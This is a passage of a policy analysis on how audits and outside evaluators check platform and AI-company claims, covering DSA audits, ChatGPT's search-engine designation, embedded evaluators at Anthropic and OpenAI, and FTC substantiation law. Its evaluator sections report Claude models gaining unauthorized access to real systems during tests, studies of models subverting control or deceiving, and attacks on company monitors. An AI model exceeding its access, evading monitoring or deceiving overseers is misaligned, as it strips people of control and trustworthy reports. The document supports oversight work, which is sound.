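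The DSA's central duties, in Articles 34 and 35, are to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to elections. EY checked how YouTube had scored its risks, including its recorded thresholds and reasons. EY's report doesn't make clear whether it questioned the scores or looked for risks that YouTube had missed. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert's review of all 19 first-round reports, found that most auditors took this procedural approach. They checked that a platform had documented a process and linked each risk to some countermeasure.

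In its YouTube report, EY wrote that it did "not express an opinion, conclusion, nor any form of assurance" on the design, operation or monitoring of algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in other reports. EY explained that algorithms may not always work as intended, which Holznagel considers a reason to test them.

EY inspected code and documents for YouTube's recommender system and found that the main factors matched the ones YouTube had published. Such an inspection can establish that YouTube describes its system correctly, but not what the system recommends to a depressed teenager. The Commission's rules require tests of algorithms only where the auditor has "reasonable doubts" about compliance. Given the amount of outside research on recommender systems, it is hard to see how an auditor could have had no such doubts.

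### The same duties on four platforms

Solarova and colleagues compared how auditors examined three duties on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in 2024. EY audited the first three platforms and KPMG audited TikTok.

| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Couldn't determine whether the options worked throughout the audit period |
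| Show minors no ads based on profiling | Said it had validated the sorting of minors and adults, without giving an accuracy figure | Accepted the age users state; Meta shows no ads to users it identifies as minors | Left TikTok's ability to determine ages unexamined |
| Don't target ads using sensitive data, such as health or political views | Checked that advertisers can't select such categories | Noted that advertisers were contractually responsible for their data | Tested whether the system blocks forbidden keywords |

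A platform could pass one of these tests and fail another without changing anything. Meta's auditor, for example, treated a user's stated age as sufficient, so a 12-year-old who claims to be 20 counts as an adult. An auditor who measured how well a platform recognizes children would count this as an error.

Solarova and colleagues also noticed that KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted the limits of its evidence, while EY gave YouTube positive conclusions on claims without published statistics. They read only the public versions of the audit reports, and EY may have put its figures in a confidential annex. But the public can't rely on figures it never sees, and a company choosing between auditors would have reason to prefer the more confident one.

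Inspection is especially weak for checking statements that the platform generates. TikTok showed users explanations of why it had recommended a video. Solarova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which accounts that had never posted a comment received the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of their videos. An auditor who checked only that TikTok displays an explanation would have passed it. Finding the fault requires an account whose history the auditor knows.

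Solarova and colleagues therefore propose adding tests with simulated users. In their example, auditors create two groups of accounts, one aged 14 to 17 and the other 18 to 25, with the same mix of interests, genders and EU countries. Software watches videos on each account's assigned topic for up to an hour a day over 20 days. The auditors then count the ads related to that topic. Unless the minors see significantly fewer of these ads than the adults, the auditors conclude that the platform is profiling minors.

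That last step needs to change, because a platform that obeys the law could fail a small test. Suppose 15% of untargeted ads match a user's interests by chance, and profiling raises the share to 30%. If the platform doesn't profile minors, auditors who check 20 ads per group would expect about three matches for minors and six for adults, a difference too small to be statistically significant. A platform that breaks the law could also pass a very large test. If it profiled minors slightly less than adults, 25% of minors' ads might match, and with 2,000 ads per group the difference would be significant. A third group of minors' accounts with no viewing history would solve both problems by showing how many ads match by chance.

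Even with a better design, simulated users behave less naturally than real ones, and auditors have to build new software for each platform. Other researchers have had trouble replicating audits that use simulated users. These audits also can't replace an auditor who has inside access, because they can't detect whether a complaints team is understaffed. They would, however, cover algorithms, on which EY declined to give assurance.

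### Duties under investigation, and X's change of auditor

EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions in its 2024 audit of Facebook, and KPMG reached no conclusion on six for TikTok. Both explained that the Commission was investigating the platform and might have important evidence that the auditor hadn't seen. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advises auditors to withhold their conclusions in many such cases. In the first round of audits, auditors reached no conclusion on whether AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had met their duties to assess and reduce systemic risks.

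Nobody has settled how far a platform must reduce a risk to "civic discourse" to comply with the Act. An auditor who approves a platform in November could see the Commission fine it in December, and then face a lawsuit or professional discipline. Albert thinks fear of this liability is the unstated reason for the disclaimers.

Vague duties justify cautious wording but don't explain all the gaps in the audits. One provision that EY skipped in its Facebook audit requires a user-friendly way to report illegal content, which an auditor can test by submitting test reports. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that permits auditors to skip duties under investigation, and EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. An auditor worried about contradicting the Commission could publish measurements without a verdict, such as "31 of our 400 test reports received no confirmation".

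The audits have gaps where outside evidence would be most useful. In 2024 KPMG gave no conclusion on whether TikTok keeps minors safe. In July 2026 the Commission accused TikTok of failing to do so, according to MediaPost's *TikTok Safety Policies For Minors Violate Digital Services Act* (2026). If KPMG had reached a conclusion in the first audit, whether positive or negative, it would have been public more than a year and a half before the accusation.

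X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, judged the disputed duties even though the Commission had opened proceedings against X in December 2023. It was the only first-round auditor to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk. FTI found that X hadn't properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but didn't produce it. X also treated its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which it leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people, purely as a safeguard. FTI expected X to consider whether leaving the posts up also created risks.

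In its implementation report, X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties. It cited the Commission's investigation, the uncertain meaning of the law, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which followed the industry group's guidance and reached no conclusion on matters the Commission was investigating.

Changing auditors is legal, and some other EU rules require it periodically to keep auditors from growing too close to their clients. X could also have had ordinary commercial reasons. But only two of the 19 original services changed auditors for the second round, and X's change removed the most specific criticism any platform had received on systemic risk. Pornhub still had FTI as its auditor in 2026, after a negative conclusion the year before.

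FTI's harsh findings on X show that an investigation doesn't prevent an auditor from reaching a conclusion. They don't prove that other auditors were too lenient, since X may have complied less. A simple reform would be to let the Commission choose the auditor and have the company pay. The company could then no longer replace a critical auditor with one it expected to stay silent.

### What the audits brought to light

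The audits have made some private rules public. Besides the 72-hour limit for complaints, they revealed how Facebook interprets its duty to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook blocks users for 24 hours in the affected country once they reach seven violations in a year. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient. Critics can now argue for a specific lower threshold, such as three violations, whereas before the audit they could say only that Facebook was too soft on repeat offenders.

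Similar disclosures would be useful for AI assistants. If an audit showed that a company defines "continually" as once a month, or counts an answer as inaccurate only after two complaints, customers could judge those definitions for themselves.

Auditors can also reject a company's reasoning. Pornhub refuses to verify users' ages across its site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected that argument and in 2026 rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The finding informed the public, but Pornhub still hasn't introduced the checks. The Commission would have to act on the finding to force a change.

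### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, or VLOSE (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot in that category. Its search function averaged 159.1 million monthly EU users over the six months to March 2026, about three and a half times the threshold for designation, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission*. OpenAI must comply with the stricter duties by January 2027 or risk fines of up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

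Under the DSA, a search engine is an intermediary service that lets users search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". According to Pinsent Masons, the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that meets this definition because it can search the web to answer prompts. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had made a similar argument six months earlier. The argument is weakest on the word "intermediary", because intermediaries mostly carry or store other people's material and ChatGPT writes its own answers. *Searching for Answers* responds that ChatGPT counts as a hosting service because it stores users' feedback, but this reading is strained. No court had ruled on the question when the essay appeared.

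It is also unclear whether the stricter duties cover answers that ChatGPT gives without searching. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) draws on Politico's reporting to give a narrow reading, in which the duties should cover a request for the names of candidates in a local election but may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say a broader reading is possible. OpenAI must assess risks from the design of its service and "related systems", and the chat function could count as a related system. They also note that the designation doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. Their comparison with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging, seems to favor the narrow reading. The "related systems" argument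 is stronger, since the same model writes both kinds of answer.

The boundary could change an audit's result. Suppose ChatGPT gives voters 10,000 answers about voting rules. It searches the web for 6,000 of them and gets 3% (180) wrong. It answers the other 4,000 without searching and gets 12% (480) wrong. An audit of search alone would report a 3% error rate, but the rate across all the answers would be 6.6%. Many voters wouldn't know whether the answer they received had come from a search.

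### What an audit of ChatGPT could cover

Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* lists yearly audits among OpenAI's new duties. The DSA imposes no general duty to be accurate, so an auditor, like a researcher requesting data, would examine errors mainly where they create a systemic risk. The audits would also cover OpenAI's transparency reports and researchers' access to data. Because OpenAI has announced ads in ChatGPT across Europe, it will need a public archive of them.

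The auditor has the authority to test outcomes on systemic risks. The Commission's rules call for the auditor to analyze whether a company's safeguards are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". If OpenAI reported that it limits election misinformation by directing voters to official sources, existing law would let the auditor draw 1,000 real answers about voting at random in each of several languages and have independent graders check them. It would also let the auditor use simulated users to find out whether ChatGPT gives different answers to someone who has revealed strong political views in earlier chats.

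The first-round audits suggest that something much weaker would also pass. Suppose OpenAI borrowed Amazon's words and listed "we continually audit for inaccurate content" among its safeguards. An auditor who worked as EY did at Facebook would ask OpenAI to define "continually", and OpenAI might answer "at least once a month". One employee reading ten answers a month would then meet that definition. The auditor could use all five ISAE 3000 techniques and still reach a positive conclusion, or could use them in a way that reveals how little the employee does.

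| Technique | Check that the ten-answer audit would pass | Check that would expose its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask the manager whether audits take place | Ask engineers which faults they fixed because of an audit |
| Inspection | Read the audit policy and one monthly report | Compare the number of answers read with the number given |
| Observation | Watch the employee grade an answer | Slip known errors into the sample and count how many the employee misses |
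| Confirmation | Ask a contractor to confirm that it supplied the grading software | Ask fact-checkers which errors they reported and when |
| Re-performance | Recalculate the total from the employee's grades | Draw 2,000 answers at random from the logs and grade them independently |

The checks in the middle column show only that a process exists. Those in the right column cost more, but grading 2,000 answers is a small expense for a company that serves well over 100 million people in the EU.

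Even a good auditor's report will come out late. The first platforms' duties began in August 2023, and their audits came out about 15 months later. On the same schedule, the first audit of ChatGPT's search function would come out in spring 2028, and OpenAI will probably have replaced the model several times by then. The auditor could reduce this problem by sampling answers from every month of the year and reporting results for each model separately. If the Commission opened an investigation in the meantime, an auditor who followed the industry group's guidance might give no conclusion on the duties in dispute.

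## Evaluators with access inside AI companies

Auditors under the DSA have access to a company because the law requires it. Some AI developers have also given outside researchers access by contract, so they can examine models, internal tests and records that the public can't see. These researchers mostly study whether a model could cause a catastrophe, for example by working against its developer. Their findings and contracts are still useful for judging everyday accuracy claims, because they show what inside access can reveal and how much of what outsiders learn a company will let them publish.

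### What outsiders can't see

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude was told in the test instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by using AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, Anthropic staff came across a set that the search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that set contained a fourth incident, from January.

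Nobody could have discovered the fourth incident by asking Claude questions, and a reader of the July announcement could not have known that the search behind it was incomplete.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the search found no further cases of similar severity. An evaluator with inside access could test how good that search was by hiding 100 transcripts of known break-ins among the others and counting how many the search finds. This would be more informative than reading unflagged transcripts at random. If evaluators read 100,000 of those and found nothing, the rest could still plausibly contain up to about 14,000 incidents.

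Inside access also lets an evaluator compare a company's public statements with its private ones. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it called it "plausible" that the real figure exceeded two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate but didn't disclose how close that estimate was to two.

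Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the finished model is too late for some dangers, because a model can cause harm while the company is still training it or using it internally. Some risks also depend on company procedures, which are the subject of claims like "We continually audit." For example, the company's monitoring software may not cover every internal use of the model.

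### The four AI Assurance Levels

Auditors may call their work an audit whether they read documents the company selected or search its systems freely. Brundage and colleagues designed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much the auditor had to take on trust. Audits at higher levels take longer and cost more because the auditor verifies more facts directly.

The last two columns of this table apply the levels to the claim "we continually audit for inaccurate content". The findings are invented, and the example assumes that the company defines "continually" as weekly.

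| Level | Access and methods | Possible conclusion | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, with heavy reliance on what the company provides; mainly examines a particular system | "The company has an audit policy and showed us reports from 12 weeks" | The company may have chosen its 12 best weeks |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the whole company | "We chose 12 weeks at random and found audits in nine" | Somebody may have written the records afterwards |
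| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again, across the company's systems and processes | "The audit records agree with system logs that the audit team can't edit" | A well-coordinated deception could cover both sets of records |
| AAL-4 | Enough direct verification to rule out significant deception by the company | "Nobody has forged or withheld records that would change our conclusion" | The company may stop auditing after the auditor leaves |

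In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level reached in practice. They recommend it as a starting point for advanced AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible, and the group wants companies and governments to fund research to make them feasible.

The claim "We continually audit" needs AAL-2. It describes what a company does over time, so testing the assistant or reading reports the company picked isn't enough to verify it. If the company skipped its audit in ten of the last 52 weeks, an auditor who checks 12 weeks at random has only about a 5% chance of missing every gap. If the company chooses the 12 weeks, the auditor may never find one. AAL-4 would be excessive for a claim about ordinary mistakes, since few companies would forge a year of records to support a vague claim on a website.

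Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically if those conditions change. For example, an auditor could write that a finding that a company runs weekly audits lapses if the company replaces its audit team. They also want auditors to set their own metrics, whereas EY accepted Facebook's definitions.

### METR's reviews at Anthropic

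Anthropic periodically publishes a risk report arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Much of the August 2026 edition is about misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument about misalignment into numbered claims, including "Expected harm from known misalignment is low" and "Threat modeling is sufficient". These are assurance claims, and a reviewer can dispute each one separately.

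METR did so on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, its reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk had probably been low in July, though they called this a best guess. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

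Why a model is judged safe matters as much as the judgment itself. If the model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do great damage, that protection weakens as models become more capable. Good monitoring might protect for longer, but METR also had doubts about Anthropic's monitoring. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers who hadn't seen those examples would probably have trusted it too much.

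METR based these conclusions only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described its review as "relatively lightweight". It could find weak arguments and missing evidence, but would have had little chance of noticing if Anthropic had copied a test result incorrectly. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes to wording and method descriptions after Anthropic's feedback.

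For METR's earlier review of the February edition, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers had somewhat more material: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. They found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion.

Five days before the October review appeared, Anthropic announced a much deeper arrangement. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff got company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings but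 can't veto the team's reports. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

A company's right to redact can still keep much of an evaluator's evidence from readers. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to METR, Anthropic redacted the majority of the most informative evidence, so readers cannot see most of the grounds for that judgment.

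METR was allowed to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which is far better than omitting evidence without telling readers. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have interpreted it differently, and no other expert outside Anthropic can examine it.

In METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But they found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which a reader could not have learned from the low-risk conclusion alone.

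METR has also tested safeguards directly. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, which METR reported in March 2026. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, reported the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. A successful attack on a monitor is stronger evidence about a company's claim that it monitors its models than anything in a policy document.

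### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI used to keep more control over publication. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) reproduced parts of OpenAI's contracts with outside testers. Testers had to submit research publications for written approval, and both their work product and the contract terms counted as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Several critical reports appeared, but readers could not know whether OpenAI had blocked others.

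On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the program much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access".

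| Arrangement | Scope | Redaction | Delay and veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | One section of a risk report | Anthropic could redact anything; it redacted nothing | Anthropic could veto; it didn't |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Risk assessments with employee-like access | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | No veto |
| OpenAI's contracts published in 2025 | Tests of models before release | Confidential information stays secret unless OpenAI permits disclosure | OpenAI had to approve publication |
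| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; whether models subvert control, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request a delay; statements by employees need its confirmation or independent proof |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run of its type; a test of monitoring is also planned | OpenAI can redact confidential information | OpenAI can request a delay |
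| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI can request redaction of non-public information | OpenAI can request a delay; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of model internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI can redact confidential information | OpenAI can request a delay |

Apollo's assignment has the clearest claims to test. One, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), is that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use", which a single attempt in OpenAI's logs would refute. Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and the questions it couldn't answer. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo treats the right to explain these gaps publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

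Transluce will see at least one internal-only model, including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. But it is allowed to publish results only on released models. Suppose it found that OpenAI's tests overlooked deception in 1% of conversations with a released model and 8% with an internal one. The public would learn only the 1% figure. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted findings, so it could act on the 8% figure. If Apollo is right that some of the gravest risks arise before release, this restriction keeps the public from seeing results on the models where those risks arise.

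Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so readers would at least know about a refusal that OpenAI didn't explain. A follow-up with broader access is planned for early 2027.

Mowshowitz points out that Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than to auditing, since its main audience is OpenAI's own staff. He welcomes the four agreements as voluntary and worthwhile but thinks they fall short of Altman's pledge. That seems right, and the agreements are also clearly better than a contract that required approval before publication.

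### What employees can tell evaluators

Evaluators learn a good deal from talking to staff, who know about undocumented shortcuts. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 raised doubts about how freely its employees can talk to evaluators.

OpenAI said it dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press, Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

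It is unclear from the public record which account is right. Even if OpenAI had a legitimate complaint about how the researchers handled secrets, their colleagues could have concluded that talking to an evaluator is risky. Employees who are unsure which facts they may share will probably say less.

Apollo's agreement also gives OpenAI control over part of what evaluators can do with what an employee tells them. If an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for two weeks in May, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule has some justification, since one employee can be mistaken. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. But a decision made in a conversation may leave no record, and OpenAI can then keep the details out of the report by refusing to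 attest.

The same difficulty would arise with the claim "we continually audit". The auditing might consist of one employee reading ten answers a month, and that employee might be the best person for an evaluator to interview. A company could make such interviews more useful by publishing a rule that staff may answer named evaluators' questions without asking a manager and will not be disciplined for honest answers.

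### External evaluation in the EU code of practice

Europe has rules on outside evaluation of the most powerful models that don't depend on a chief executive's promise. The EU's AI Act, a separate law from the DSA, requires the makers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

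The code's chapter on safety and security requires a company to have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. There are two exceptions. A company doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It also doesn't need them if it searched early and found nobody suitable, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

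After release, the company must give enough outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay their findings for more than 30 business days.

These duties give evaluators protections that they would otherwise have to negotiate. But the company still selects the evaluators, and applying the exceptions requires judgment. The code also focuses on a few grave dangers: chemical and biological weapons, large cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. A company could therefore comply fully without letting anyone check how often its assistant gets a drug dose wrong.

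### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

An evaluator that needs a company's money has a reason to please it. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offers payment to all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. This rules out paying for a favorable result, but an evaluator that hopes for another contract can still soften its report. Transluce has avoided part of the problem by taking no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and workspace. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which should make it easier to do without any one company's fee, though donors can also have interests of their own.

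Evaluators can depend on AI companies for more than money. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or be financially or operationally dependent on it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify people with such ties. Gyges also considers METR too small for the task and objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at will.

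METR has publicly criticized Anthropic's evidence, monitoring and estimates in its reviews, which suggests that it doesn't simply approve what the company writes. The objection that a company can revoke an evaluator's access is harder to answer. An evaluator may be willing to publish an awkward finding but hesitate over one that would end its access to everything else, even if it is well funded and on good terms with the company.

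The companies also choose who gets access. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is sensible when people will handle valuable secrets, but a company could use the same power to exclude a known critic. Even where the law requires an audit, a company can replace an auditor that criticizes it, as X did under the DSA.

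Brundage and colleagues recommend public disclosure of financial relationships, standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. OpenAI's protocol has provisions on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Brundage and colleagues also want urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. One possibility is a common fund that each developer would pay into according to its size. A separate body would assign the auditors, so no developer could reward a favorable report with another contract.

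The auditors would also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The US Congress created that board in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The AI version would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could, for example, reopen a sample of finished audits to check whether the evidence supported the conclusions.

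Such a body would deal well with careless auditors, but on its own it wouldn't help an honest auditor whom a company had locked out. AI audits therefore also need a legal right of access for auditors, like the one in the DSA.

The right to publish can partly make up for weak independence. If an evaluator must hide evidence but may say so, readers can give its conclusion less weight. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Readers could then compare evaluators' restrictions without piecing them together from blog posts.

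### Reasons for withholding evidence

Companies have some good reasons not to share everything. Anthropic says that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It described its redactions in METR's November study as an attempt to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

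Secrets can also leak from an evaluator. In March 2026, attackers stole a METR access key for public AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

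These risks are a stronger reason to control how evaluators handle evidence than to keep evaluators out. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on company premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to analyze or summarize material that the company can't share directly. The AI's output needs its own check, since a summary can omit what the auditor was looking for.

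Accuracy audits would also raise a privacy concern, because the evidence is mostly users' private conversations, including ones about illnesses, debts and divorces. Even if the company removes names and evaluators publish only totals, the evaluators may be able to identify someone from details such as a rare disease and a small town. The company should therefore be able to withhold particular conversations, but it should report how many it withheld. If it withheld 300 from a random sample of 2,000, readers would know that the published error rate covered only 85% of the sample.

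Confidentiality has drawbacks even when the evaluator is honest and skilled. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims structured enough to verify. Because the field is so young, outside researchers need to see the evidence to work out what makes a good test. If a small group of evaluators sees everything and the public gets only their opinion, other scientists can't find the evaluators' mistakes. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

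Cotra's argument is strongest where experts disagree about methods. It doesn't require companies to publish a training technique or instructions for a cyberattack. A useful rule would be to ask what a competitor or criminal could do with each redacted item. A diagram of a new training method could save a rival months of work, but knowing how many answers an audit team read in June wouldn't save it any.

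### Catastrophic risks and everyday errors

None of these projects was designed to measure how often an assistant gives ordinary users a wrong answer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, examined the danger from AI agents used inside those companies. The evaluators at OpenAI are studying deception, sabotage and monitoring. Anthropic's risk reports cover catastrophes, so they would not normally include a false statement about an election or a pension.

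This is a defensible use of scarce experts, since a model that sabotaged its developer could do far more harm than one that misquotes a newspaper. But it means a company can truthfully advertise its independent evaluators when nobody independent has checked its accuracy. Customers shouldn't take METR's name on a safety page as support for a claim about factual errors.

Brundage and colleagues propose a broader framework. They list false medical information among the system failures that developers need to prevent, and they want auditors to verify companies' claims about unreliable behavior. An accuracy audit would also need less unusual expertise than a search for hidden sabotage. A small team with doctors, lawyers and a statistician could sample the answers, grade them, and compare the error rate it finds with the company's. In the same visit, it could read the audit team's records for randomly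 chosen weeks.

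## Court and regulator cases over accuracy and safety claims

Most outside evaluators can examine an AI company's records only if the company agrees, but a regulator or court can order the company to hand them over. In the United States, a company that advertises a factual claim about its product should have evidence for it before anyone asks.

### The duty to hold evidence

A seller that makes a factual claim about a product must already have evidence for it, called substantiation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, established this duty in 1972 in a case about Pfizer's advertisements for a sunburn treatment. If a company advertises an AI assistant as 95% accurate but first tests it after the FTC inquires, the company broke the law when it ran the advertisement, even if the test shows 96% accuracy. The FTC might still decide not to pursue the case.

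The amount of evidence a seller needs depends on the product, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing and what experts in the field consider reasonable. A tool that checks drug doses therefore needs stronger evidence than one that suggests crossword answers.

When a claim needs scientific support, the FTC requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence". Its *Decision and Order* against Workado, a software company, defines this as tests, analyses, research or studies that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, and that the profession generally accepts as giving accurate and reliable results. The evidence must also be sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness, and Workado must have it every time it repeats a claim.

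The last two requirements would be demanding for an AI assistant, because a test of last year's model is poor evidence about this year's. The condition about professional acceptance is harder to apply, because experts don't yet agree on how to grade an assistant's answers. The law firm Crowell & Moring also notes in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standards of evidence for AI performance claims are still developing.

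### Workado's 98%

Workado, formerly Content at Scale, sold a $49-a-month subscription to a tool meant to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text. The company advertised 98% accuracy, sometimes 98.3%, on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and said it had trained the tool on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway, not Workado, built and trained the model behind the tool. They made it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on summaries of academic papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took its 98.3% figure from the students' results on academic text and never tested the tool on marketing copy, which was most of what its customers submitted.

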